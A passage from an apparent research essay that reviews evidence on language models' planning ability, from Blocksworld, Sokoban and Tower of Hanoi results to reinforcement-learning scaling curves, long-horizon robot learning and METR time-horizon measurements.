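Other researchers found that reasoning models fail on much smaller problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on BlocksWorld-XXL, a set of 200 problems written in English with 5 to 100 blocks each. All three models solved 20% or fewer of the 30-block problems. Two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are reasoning models from the same period as those that did well elsewhere.

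The two sets of Blocksworld results conflict less than they seem to. Bohnet and colleagues' 50-block problem with a 22-action solution had only two blocks in its goal. In BlocksWorld-XXL, the goal covers all the blocks, so a 30-block problem can need up to about 120 actions. Both Flash models are also cheaper, weaker members of their families, and results in Corrêa and colleagues' tests varied enormously between models. The English descriptions probably don't explain the difference, since the PlanBench researchers found that earlier models did better in English than in PDDL.

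Gemini 3 Flash did badly at 30 blocks in BlocksWorld-XXL, but it was the only model whose performance did not fall sharply when *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) raised its Blocksworld problems to 50 blocks. This disagreement is harder to explain because the two papers share authors and both use Blocksworld. The most likely causes are differences in the prompts and in how the researchers generated the problems. A single result at a given number of blocks is therefore poor evidence of a fixed limit.

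#### Extra conditions

Huang and colleagues mainly studied how language models handle familiar problems with an unfamiliar condition added. They added one sentence to each problem, such as a requirement to move the yellow block immediately after moving the red one. Some conditions made the problem impossible, such as a ban on stacks higher than one block when the goal was a taller stack. The added sentence often halved the success rate. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model they tested, dropped by around 30%.

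Adding a condition to a problem is closer to ordinary planning than adding more blocks. A company's delivery problem usually comes with odd conditions, such as a customer who accepts deliveries only before noon. Part of the drop in performance is unavoidable, because a condition can make a problem harder for any planner. But some of the errors were plans that ignored the condition or claimed to solve an impossible problem, and the need for a longer search doesn't explain those. The study has no results for the top models of 2026, so it's unclear how much of the weakness remains.

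#### Counting squares in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, removed nearly all the difficulty from Sokoban. Each level is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between, so the only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. The researchers drew the corridors in text characters, with lengths from 5 to 100 squares in four orientations, and tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy fell quickly beyond about 25 to 30 moves.

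Monti and colleagues suggest "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity" that longer thinking may not overcome. Their evidence points to a narrower problem with counting, since the models mostly went wrong by miscounting squares, and a corridor offers no choices that would require planning. DeepSeek-R1 solved 10 of the 45 real Sokoban tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' test, which used PDDL files instead of a map. These files name every square and list which squares are next to each other, so the model doesn't have to count characters. However, R1 solved none of these tasks once random strings replaced the names, so its ability to solve Sokoban was not robust.

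Monti and colleagues capped each answer at 32,768 tokens, which was more than enough for a correct answer, since GPT-5-mini used only about 30 extra tokens for each extra square. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same reasoning until they hit the cap, and a higher cap wouldn't help a model stuck in a loop.

The researchers also let GPT-5-mini describe the level in PDDL and call a classical planner. This helped only modestly, mainly because the model made the same counting mistakes when it described the corridor, so the planner found a correct solution for a corridor of the wrong length.

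#### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models fail completely beyond a certain level of difficulty. The researchers used puzzles they could enlarge step by step, including the Tower of Hanoi. Past the point of failure, the models wrote less reasoning. Giving the models the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help.

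*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the models might have run out of room to write the answer. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write. A model with 64,000 tokens that lists each move once can solve 12 discs (4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens) but not 13. If it has to repeat the whole list of moves at each step, it needs about 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens, and the limit falls to 6 discs. The first version of the comment confused 5 and 10 tokens per move, an error the critics later corrected.

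The objection is valid for very large towers, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller ones. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it. The Apple researchers also noted that the models failed sooner on a puzzle about jumping checkers, though it takes fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi.

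Another criticism, that some of the problems given to the models were impossible, was plainly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that a boat with three seats can't get more than five pairs across under these rules. The Apple researchers then limited their analysis of this puzzle to five pairs or fewer.

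The remaining results are good evidence that the reasoning models of mid-2025 made mistakes when following long procedures. They are weaker evidence about the models' ability to choose a plan, because the Tower of Hanoi has a well-known solution and the difficulty lies in carrying it out. A few months later, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which shows that such failures don't set a general limit on plan length.

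#### Letting the model use a planner

Most of these tests don't let the model call a planning program, as a sensible user would. In BlocksWorld-XXL, Jiang and colleagues also asked the models to translate each problem into PDDL for a classical planner. Gemini 3 Flash, which could hardly solve 30-block problems directly, translated every problem correctly up to 100 blocks. The planner often ran out of time on the largest problems, so the researchers counted a perfect translation as a success. That is reasonable for Blocksworld, where a valid plan always exists and is easy to find, but it would overstate the method's performance in harder domains.

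Even translating a problem into PDDL takes a lot of work when a short description covers a huge problem. A warehouse manager might write that all even-numbered items out of 10,000 are in one stack, but stating this in PDDL takes thousands of lines. Jiang and colleagues had the models write a short Python program to generate those lines instead. Accuracy improved, and the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant as the problems grew. For such problems, writing a short program would take far less compute than increasing reasoning a thousandfold.

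The extra conditions in Huang and colleagues' study also hurt translation. When they combined the conditions with disguised names, success fell by two thirds or more. A planner can't correct a language model's errors in translating the problem.

### What caused the rise

None of these studies includes the leading models released since the summer of 2026, and none was designed to separate the effects of compute from those of new methods. But some pairs of models differ mainly in one respect. The first two rows of the table use PlanBench, and the others use Corrêa and colleagues' 360 harder tasks.

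| Main difference | Models compared | Ordinary names | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 405B | 34% to 63% | 0% to 0.8% |
| Reasoning training and longer thinking | GPT-4o to o1-preview | 36% to 98% | 0% to 53% |
| Reasoning training and longer thinking, plus other changes | GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 6% to 57% | 0% to 42% |
| Newer generation of reasoning model | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% to 68% | 39% to 64% |

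Larger pre-training runs helped when the problems used familiar names. GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-3, which is close to the smaller of the two increases that forecasters disagree about. The score on ordinary Blocksworld rose from about 7% to about 34%, although OpenAI also changed its methods between the two models. GPT-4 still solved almost none of the same problems when the names were disguised. If robust planning includes planning in unfamiliar settings, pre-training had produced very little of it by 2024.

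The improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview is the clearest evidence that a change of method produced gains. OpenAI's full o1 has practically the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o, and Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1-preview was built on a modified GPT-4o. If so, the improvement came from reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason at length, and from the extra computation this reasoning uses, rather than from better text prediction.

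The effects of training and longer reasoning are harder to separate. Epoch AI attributed about half of o1's advantage on science and mathematics questions to training and half to longer reasoning, but none of these planning studies tested one model with different amounts of reasoning on the same problems. Asking older models to write out their steps helped little on larger planning problems, so longer reasoning was apparently of limited use until models were trained to use it.

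DeepSeek-R1's performance also suggests that the method mattered more than the size of the pre-training run. DeepSeek had trained the underlying network cheaply, yet R1 solved 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, about three quarters of the way from GPT-4.1's 20 to GPT-5's 205. On the versions with obfuscated names, its score was about 60% of the way between theirs. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies, and nobody ran DeepSeek's original network on these tasks.

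Changes in training can also improve planning without a larger network. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on failed attempts as well as correct solutions. A validator marked where an attempt had gone wrong, and the model learned to return to the last point from which it could still succeed. Compared with training on correct solutions alone, this raised the success rate by 13 percentage points on Blocksworld and by 73 points in a maze where dead ends became visible only after several moves. Generating the failed attempts takes extra compute, but more training on correct solutions would not have shown the model how to recover.

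#### Whether GPT-5's jump counts as scaling

Corrêa and colleagues think the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from training for problems that require reasoning. That supports the view that more compute is enough only if "existing methods" include this kind of training.

On the strict reading, which holds GPT-4.1's training recipe fixed, the improvement came from a new method. GPT-4.1 answers without long reasoning, and these results give no evidence that a hundred times more of the same training would have raised the number of obfuscated tasks it solved from zero to 152. GPT-5 also took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

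The answer changes if the fixed recipe is o1's, because that recipe already included reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI had about a year to apply more of it before GPT-5. While o1-preview solved fewer than a quarter of the problems with 6 to 20 blocks, GPT-5 solved nearly half of a set with problems of up to 477 blocks. Some of the improvement came from scaling, but OpenAI also changed its data and its models, and these tests can't show how much each change contributed.

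Under the looser reading, which lets developers combine known techniques, the jump to GPT-5 counts as scaling even when measured from GPT-4.1. OpenAI had released o1-preview seven months before GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek had published a working recipe for reasoning training in January 2025. A forecaster in April 2025 could have predicted GPT-5's planning scores by assuming OpenAI would apply known reasoning training to a strong network and let it think for longer. The loosest reading also counts the invention of reasoning training as scaling, because it includes anything researchers discover with the help of more compute.

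For a forecast that starts in late 2026, reasoning training is part of the fixed recipe under any interpretation of "without new algorithms", so the most relevant comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are both reasoning models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84 more tasks with ordinary names and 89 more with obfuscated names. In Rovers, which needs several vehicles to work together, the number of tasks solved rose from 6 to 16. In Sokoban, where mistakes can be permanent, it rose only from 11 to 15. Corrêa and colleagues give no compute figures for either model, so their results can't be used to calculate how many tasks are gained per tenfold increase in compute.

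## Returns to more reinforcement learning and longer thinking

A forecast that keeps today's methods fixed depends heavily on what 100 or 1,000 times more reinforcement learning or thinking would do. No lab has published a curve showing how planning ability changes with either one over that range. The closest evidence comes from mathematics problems, video games and simulated robots, and the results vary widely with the training method.

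### One score for a whole attempt

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, and a program gives each correct answer 1 point and each wrong one 0. If four answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these differences. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a procedure of this kind, with 16 answers to each of 48 problems in every batch. An agent that runs programs or browses the web can learn the same way. Its attempts include actions and their results as well as reasoning, but the score still comes at the end.

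When the 16 answers to a problem are all wrong or all right, they all get the average score, and the model learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues therefore leave such problems out of the calculation, and permanently drop any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time.

Long tasks take a lot of compute to train on because the model gets only one score for a large amount of work. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in these experiments an answer could run to about 14,000 tokens and receive a single score. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as pre-training does.

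A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information. The average amount is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success, and it reaches one bit only when p is 50%. If a task that the model completes half the time is made ten times longer, each attempt takes about ten times as much compute and is less likely to succeed. If the failure rate stays constant throughout the task, the chance of success falls to 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, and an attempt provides only 0.011 bits on average. Each unit of compute then provides about 900 times less information. With the gentler decline that Ord fitted to AI agents, the chance of success falls to 6%, and each unit of compute provides about 30 times less information.

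This estimate is crude because developers can start with short tasks and lengthen them as the model improves, or give credit for completed parts. But under the harsher assumption, making tasks ten times longer would use up nearly all of a thousandfold increase in compute.

### The horizon-length hypothesis

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting report used what people now call the horizon-length hypothesis, which holds that the longer a task's feedback takes to arrive, the more compute an AI needs to learn the task. *AI Timelines* gives the examples of balancing a broom, where feedback comes in less than a second, and running a company, where it can take a year.

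In this framework, training compute equals the compute per second of experience, times the number of data points, times the seconds of experience per data point. If the other factors stay the same, a thousandfold increase in compute allows a thousandfold longer horizon. A system that had mastered one-hour tasks could then master 1,000-hour tasks, or about half a year of full-time work. This estimate is more generous than the information estimate above because it assumes that a longer task needs no more attempts than a short one.

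Daniel Kokotajlo thought the framework required far too much training on long tasks. As he recalled, Cotra's report gave most weight to scenarios with medium or long horizons, with "medium" meaning an average of 10⁴ to 10⁶ seconds per data point, or roughly three hours to twelve days. He expected training to consist mostly of short predictions, with a much smaller number of long tasks. His figures were 100 trillion data points of predicting the next moment and at most 100 million tasks of a million seconds each.

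If a short data point counts as one second, the long part of Kokotajlo's proposal contains as much experience as the short part. The short part has 10¹⁴ × 1 = 10¹⁴ seconds, and the long part has 10⁸ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁴ seconds. The proposal still requires far less experience than making all 100 trillion data points a million seconds long, which would take 500,000 times as much as the two parts together. If a short data point is instead a token that represents a tenth of a second, the long part is ten times the size of the short one.

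The long part alone comes to 3.2 million years, about 70 times the practice that OpenAI Five had at Dota 2. A model can work much faster than a person and in many copies at once, so this much practice is more feasible than it sounds for tasks that run entirely on computers. It would be infeasible for tasks that have to wait for suppliers or customers.

Cotra replied that she now agreed with Kokotajlo on this point. Language models trained on short tasks, plus some "tinkering", now looked to her like the default route to advanced AI, and this was the biggest change in her updated forecast. She still expected that weaknesses, such as models' limited ability to learn from what they read during a task, would make a larger model necessary. She and Ege Erdil also didn't expect transfer to improve much within the next few years, which is a problem for Kokotajlo's proposal because it needs skills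 learned on short tasks to carry over to long ones.

Labs followed something like his plan at first. DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model, which was 3.75% of the pre-training compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. The share then rose quickly. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

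### What the o1 charts imply

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One shows how the score rose with more reinforcement learning, and the other how it rose with more thinking. In October 2025, Ord compared their slopes. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

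The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half the slope for thinking, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore gives the same improvement as increasing thinking by a factor of 1,000^(1/2), or about 32. The readings give a ratio of 33 to 60 points, slightly more than half, which would raise that factor to 45.

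Ord also noted that reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training, so the early increases cost almost nothing. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 suggested that xAI was already spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. The table shows how further increases affect the total cost of training when pre-training stays the same.

| Increase in reinforcement learning | Thinking it is worth, at half the slope | Training bill, if RL starts at 1% of pre-training | Training bill, if RL starts equal to pre-training |
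|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 1.1× | 5.5× |
| 100× | 10× | 2× | 50× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 11× | 500× |

Ord concluded that the period when reinforcement learning could deliver gains with little compute was nearly over, and that most further gains from compute would come from longer thinking, which users pay for on every task.

These slopes rest on limited evidence and may not hold in general. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so Ord inferred the hundredfold range from the spacing of the tick marks. The charts cover one model on one set of short problems, each with a single correct answer. Ord found a similar slope for thinking with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and on a set of visual puzzles, although some models level off below 80%. For reinforcement learning he had only OpenAI's charts, including a later one on which the score rose from about 26% to 88% as compute grew ten-thousandfold.

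The ratio of the slopes is still about one half when accuracy is measured in log-odds, which avoids the distortion caused by percentages being capped at 100. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16, and going from 33% to 66% multiplies them by about 4, which is half as large an increase on a logarithmic scale.

More importantly, an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute leaves out how they affect each other. Without reinforcement learning, a model gets little out of thinking for longer, and Ord himself attributes most of the improvement in reasoning models to the longer thinking that this training made possible. A lab can also train the next model on the correct answers that a model finds by thinking for a long time.

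The uncertainty grows when Ord extends the estimate to pre-training. He calculates that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He gets this figure by assuming that a hundredfold increase in training is worth 1,000 times more thinking, then squaring the 1,000. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, a hundredfold increase in training is worth only 225 times more search, and the result falls to about 50,000.

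Ord expected slower progress partly because he thought pre-training had stalled. That expectation now looks wrong, because OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen faster since early 2026. His estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning remains untested.

### Curves that flatten

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on problems from a set of 53,000 and tested it on 1,000 others from the same set. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

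R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

How much 100 or 1,000 times more compute would help depends heavily on the curve's steepness, B. One comparison gives a B of about 2 for the best recipe, which means a model has made 1% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. A hundredfold increase from the lower point therefore covers nearly the whole gain, and further compute adds almost nothing. The o1 chart is far more gradual. If its scores could run from 0 to 100%, the rise from 33% to 66% would correspond to a B of only about 0.3, and another thousandfold increase would take the score from 66% to 94%. It isn't clear which of these curves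 a model learning to plan would follow.

The performance ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, which is an engineering change rather than a conceptual advance. Other popular adjustments mostly changed how fast the model reached its ceiling. Some choices that looked better early on, such as smaller batches, performed worse with more compute.

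More compute can also raise the performance ceiling if a developer uses it for longer answers or a larger model. A model allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 learned more slowly at first but ended up performing better. A much larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A lab that ran the same training on the same model for 1,000 times longer would therefore get a poor result that understated what existing methods can achieve. It would make more sense to increase the model size, batch size and answer length together.

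The curves gave good forecasts over small increases in compute. From the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, Khatri and colleagues correctly predicted the score at 100,000, twice the compute. For the larger model, their forecast held over a factor of nearly 3. They leave tasks with many rounds of action to future work.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, like Ord's. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight. After that, a model trained on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code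 began to level off, including on ACPBench, a test of reasoning about actions and plans. Forecasts were also less reliable for planning and coding than for mathematics.

The choice of curve matters much more when extrapolating to 100 times the compute than to twice the compute. Suppose a model scores 60% and has been gaining 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute. Extending a straight line gives 90% after two more tenfold increases, but an S-curve that fits the same history could level off at 70%.

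### Forecasts across a factor of 100

Small agents in video games allow a longer test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used one simple algorithm from 2016 and varied the network size, the amount of practice and a few settings by formula. The agents played Starpilot, a spaceship shooting game, and Craftax, in which an agent has to survive, fight enemies and find its way down through a series of levels. Both games generate new levels each time, so memorising a level doesn't help.

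Average scores were hard to extrapolate, and in Craftax they didn't fit a simple curve. So Zheng and colleagues had pairs of agents play the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and turned the results into Elo ratings. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, close to the rates for chess and Go programs.

Forecasts of the agents' ratings at 10¹⁹ FLOP, based on runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, were about 80 points too high for both agents, a moderate error for a hundredfold extrapolation. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 123 points, little more than half the expected gain, so the returns to compute may have started to diminish.

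The Craftax agent set a record score of 54.0% after 135 billion frames of play. The best published result before it was 20.6%, by an agent that had played 4 billion frames. This is strong evidence that an old algorithm can go much further with more compute. But a rating only ranks agents against each other. At 224 rating points per tenfold increase in compute, an agent with 1,000 times the compute would beat the smaller one on 98% of levels, and it might still be far from finishing the game.

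Agents in Craftax first learned to fight, then largely stopped once they learned to enter the dungeon, which gave more reward. They stopped even though later levels require them to defeat enemies. During this change, a smaller network temporarily did better than a larger one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment.

### A thousand times more data on long tasks

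The clearest failure of scale comes from simulated robots. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing methods would solve long, complicated tasks given enough data. It studied *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recordings of past behaviour. Researchers usually use about a million recorded steps, but this study generated up to a billion for each task.

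In one task, a robot arm has to move eight cubes to new positions. Two others use Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also changes its neighbours, on boards of 4 × 5 and 4 × 6. In the last, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. The recordings showed the robots doing random but competent things, such as picking up one cube after another, so an agent had to work out how to combine these actions to reach a given goal.

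Park and colleagues removed every other difficulty they could by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and leaving out test goals unlike anything in the recordings. With fewer objects, similar data was enough for standard methods to do well.

They then trained four standard methods on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps. None solved all four tasks. Performance often levelled off far below 100%, and every method failed completely on the task with eight cubes, even after training on a billion steps.

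This experiment increased the data a thousandfold but kept the length of training at 5 million updates. The researchers therefore also tried networks up to 35 times larger, the biggest of which took eight days to train. The larger networks helped on some tasks but not on the one with eight cubes. Nine other sets of changes, including to learning rates, batch sizes and network types, didn't fix the problem either. The researchers acknowledge that an even larger network with a lower learning rate might have done better, but they lacked the resources to try it.

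#### How errors build up in value estimates

Park and colleagues trace much of the failure to the way many of these methods learn value functions, which estimate how well things will go from each state. In *temporal-difference learning*, the agent adjusts its estimate for each state to agree with its estimate for the next one. Any error in the later estimate carries over to the earlier one, which also has an error of its own. If every step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, an estimate 512 steps from the goal is off by 5.12.

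They tested this with an imaginary combination lock. The agent starts at one end of a row of states and has two actions to choose from at each. The right action moves it one step forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The rows had between 256 and 4,096 states.

The standard version of the algorithm learned from the next state. Another learned from the state 64 steps ahead, adding the rewards along the way to the estimate at the end, which shortened a chain of 4,096 links to 64. Both versions matched the estimates they were learning from about equally well. But the standard version was much further from the true values, its errors grew with distance from the goal, and its performance fell faster as the row got longer. A larger network or slower learning helped little or not at all.

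#### What a shorter horizon changed

On many of the robot tasks, looking several steps ahead greatly improved one of the standard methods, with the same network and an otherwise unchanged training objective. The method learned faster and performed better at the end of training.

Shortening the decision horizon helped on different tasks. Even with perfect value estimates, an agent has to learn the right small movement for every combination of current state and distant goal, which gets more complicated as the goal gets further away. Park and colleagues therefore trained one part of the agent to choose a nearby subgoal and another to reach it. Simple imitation of the recordings then achieved some success with the eight cubes, where all the standard methods without this split had scored zero.

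Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. It proposes several subgoals that resemble the recorded behaviour, estimates how good each is, and picks the best. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks. Both used the original small networks, so the improvement didn't come from extra model size.

No method mastered all four tasks, though. SHARSA has only two levels of planning, so errors still build up over very long tasks. Its results didn't always improve with more data, and it works best if the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches.

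This is a problem for the view that more compute is enough even if methods stay strictly fixed. It is less of a problem if "without new algorithms" still allows existing techniques, because looking several steps ahead and setting subgoals are both well known. It also gives some support to LeCun's emphasis on hierarchical planning.

The lesson applies only partly to language models. The procedure that Khatri and colleagues use has no chain of value estimates. Because it relies only on each attempt's final score, errors can't build up in this way, but the model also learns very little from each long attempt. Sutskever hopes that value functions will make that learning more efficient. If developers train these functions by temporal-difference learning, errors may build up again.

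### Agents with a thousand layers

In other simulated robot tasks, making the network bigger produced new behaviour. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) expanded an agent's networks from the usual 4 layers to as many as 1,024. At a fixed width, that multiplies the compute per step by about 250, which is within the range forecasters argue about.

The agents learned from their own practice, without demonstrations. Their algorithm, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a network to tell whether a given state comes later in the same attempt or belongs to a different one. The network thereby learns which actions tend to lead to which states, so the agent can use it to choose actions that lead to its goal.

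Deepening the network from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved results two- to fivefold on tasks with a robot arm, more than 20-fold in some long mazes and more than 50-fold on tasks with a humanoid. The gains often came suddenly at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, but with 16 it walked there. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 64-layer agent struggled and collapsed, while a 256-layer agent learned to vault over the wall.

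Some of this looks like better planning. In one maze, a four-legged robot has to start by walking away from its goal. A 4-layer network rated positions by their straight-line distance from the goal, whereas a 64-layer network had learned the shape of the maze. In another experiment, the agents practised only on trips of up to 3 units and then had to make trips of up to 6. The 4-layer agent managed only the easiest of these longer trips, while the 64-layer agent sometimes managed the hardest. It had joined short trips into a longer one, which is the kind of transfer that Kokotajlo's proposal needs.

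These results conflict less with Park and colleagues' than they first seem to, and the two papers share an author, Benjamin Eysenbach. Wang and colleagues found that methods based on temporal-difference learning stopped improving at 4 layers and sometimes got worse with more. Extra depth also did little for their own method when it learned from recordings like those Park and colleagues used. Deep networks helped when the agent could explore with them, since a better agent reaches more places and collects better data. A deep network that learned from a shallow agent's experience did about as badly as a shallow network.

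So a 250-fold increase in compute can bring entirely new skills or nothing, depending on the algorithm and the source of the data. Training such deep networks also required known stabilizing techniques, and even then the researchers had to limit the part that chooses actions to 512 layers.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it more likely to use those it already has. If it only does the latter, more reinforcement learning can't raise the limit set by pre-training.

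One way to test whether training widens the range of problems a model can solve is to allow it many attempts at each. *Pass@1* is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, and *Pass@1024* is the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises Pass@1 but lowers Pass@1024, the model has become more reliable on some problems but no longer solves others that it used to solve occasionally. Some earlier studies found this pattern, while others reported that longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve.

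In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues found that Pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) usually rose while Pass@1024 (the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts) fell. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes to their targets, their Qwen model improved on both measures after training only on mathematics. Its Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%.

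They also sorted the model's solutions to 240 questions by general approach, using 16 answers per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after training used an approach that was missing from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These approaches may not have been new to the model, because an approach that the original model takes 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing approaches is enough to explain both gains and losses in Pass@1024.

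Sharpening can be very valuable for planning. Raising the chance of a correct step from 90% to 99.9% allows far longer plans, even though it teaches the model nothing it couldn't already do. The gains are limited when a good plan needs something the model almost never tries. With 1,000 times more attempts, training can discover strategies that are about 1,000 times rarer. If a strategy requires several unusual steps in a row, and the model has a one in ten chance of trying each, the extra attempts add only three more unusual steps. A curriculum that rewards shorter sequences along the way could get further.

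It is also uncertain how far practice in one field helps in another. The same mathematics training had opposite effects on the performance of Qwen and Google's Gemma on many tasks outside mathematics. Developers therefore can't assume that more practice on mathematics problems with checkable answers will improve planning.

### Thinking compared with model size

*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, October 2026) directly compares thinking with model size on a planning test. The test has 1,000 problems in Bangla about everyday life in Bangladesh, such as booking clinic appointments, planning ferry journeys and sharing out relief rice. Each has a single correct answer, and 256 are impossible, often by a narrow margin. In one, a student must spend 10 minutes printing an exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then travel 25 minutes to the exam centre. She can arrive in time if the gate closes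 at 8:45, but not if it closes at 8:30.

| Model | All problems correct | Correct plans, possible problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 30.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion, with thinking | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning effort | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning effort | 98.7% | 98.4% |

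The middle column overstates the weaker models' ability, because a program that always answered "impossible" would score 25.6%. On problems that do have a solution, making the Qwen model 13.5 times larger raised its score by about 15 points, and letting the largest one think raised it by another 57. At 4.1 points per doubling in size, the model without thinking would need 14 more doublings, or about 16,000 times as many parameters, to match the score with thinking. The rate is unlikely to stay constant that far, but the comparison strongly favours thinking over size.

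Both 27-billion-parameter results come from the same trained network, so thinking explains the whole difference between them. But the network had already learned to use thinking, so the comparison doesn't show how much a network without that training would gain. Simply training on correct answers helped little when Masud and colleagues tried it on the smallest Qwen model. After training on 834 of the problems and their solutions, the model's share of correct plans on the rest rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%, and it mostly learned to answer "impossible".

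Even with thinking, Qwen did worse on harder problems. It found the correct plan for 91.6% of the easy solvable problems and 59.6% of the hard ones, which combine more than 20 constraints and facts. Without thinking, the figures were 37.2% and 7.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol got only 13 of the 1,000 problems wrong. In one of them, it scheduled an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test when the instructions required 45. All the problems state every relevant fact at the start, and the model never has to carry out its plan or change it when something unexpected happens.

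## Long tasks in software, games and work

Long tasks resemble ordinary planning more closely than formal puzzles do, because the planner has to look for facts and change the plan when a guess turns out to be wrong. The results are also harder to interpret, because a model can fail through ignorance or bad coding as well as bad planning.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, though for some tasks METR has to rely on an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

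METR fits a curve to the agent's results, which can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the length of the task, p is the chance of success, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR published a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). With those two points, b is about 0.56. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete 26% of eight-hour tasks and 9% of 40-hour tasks.

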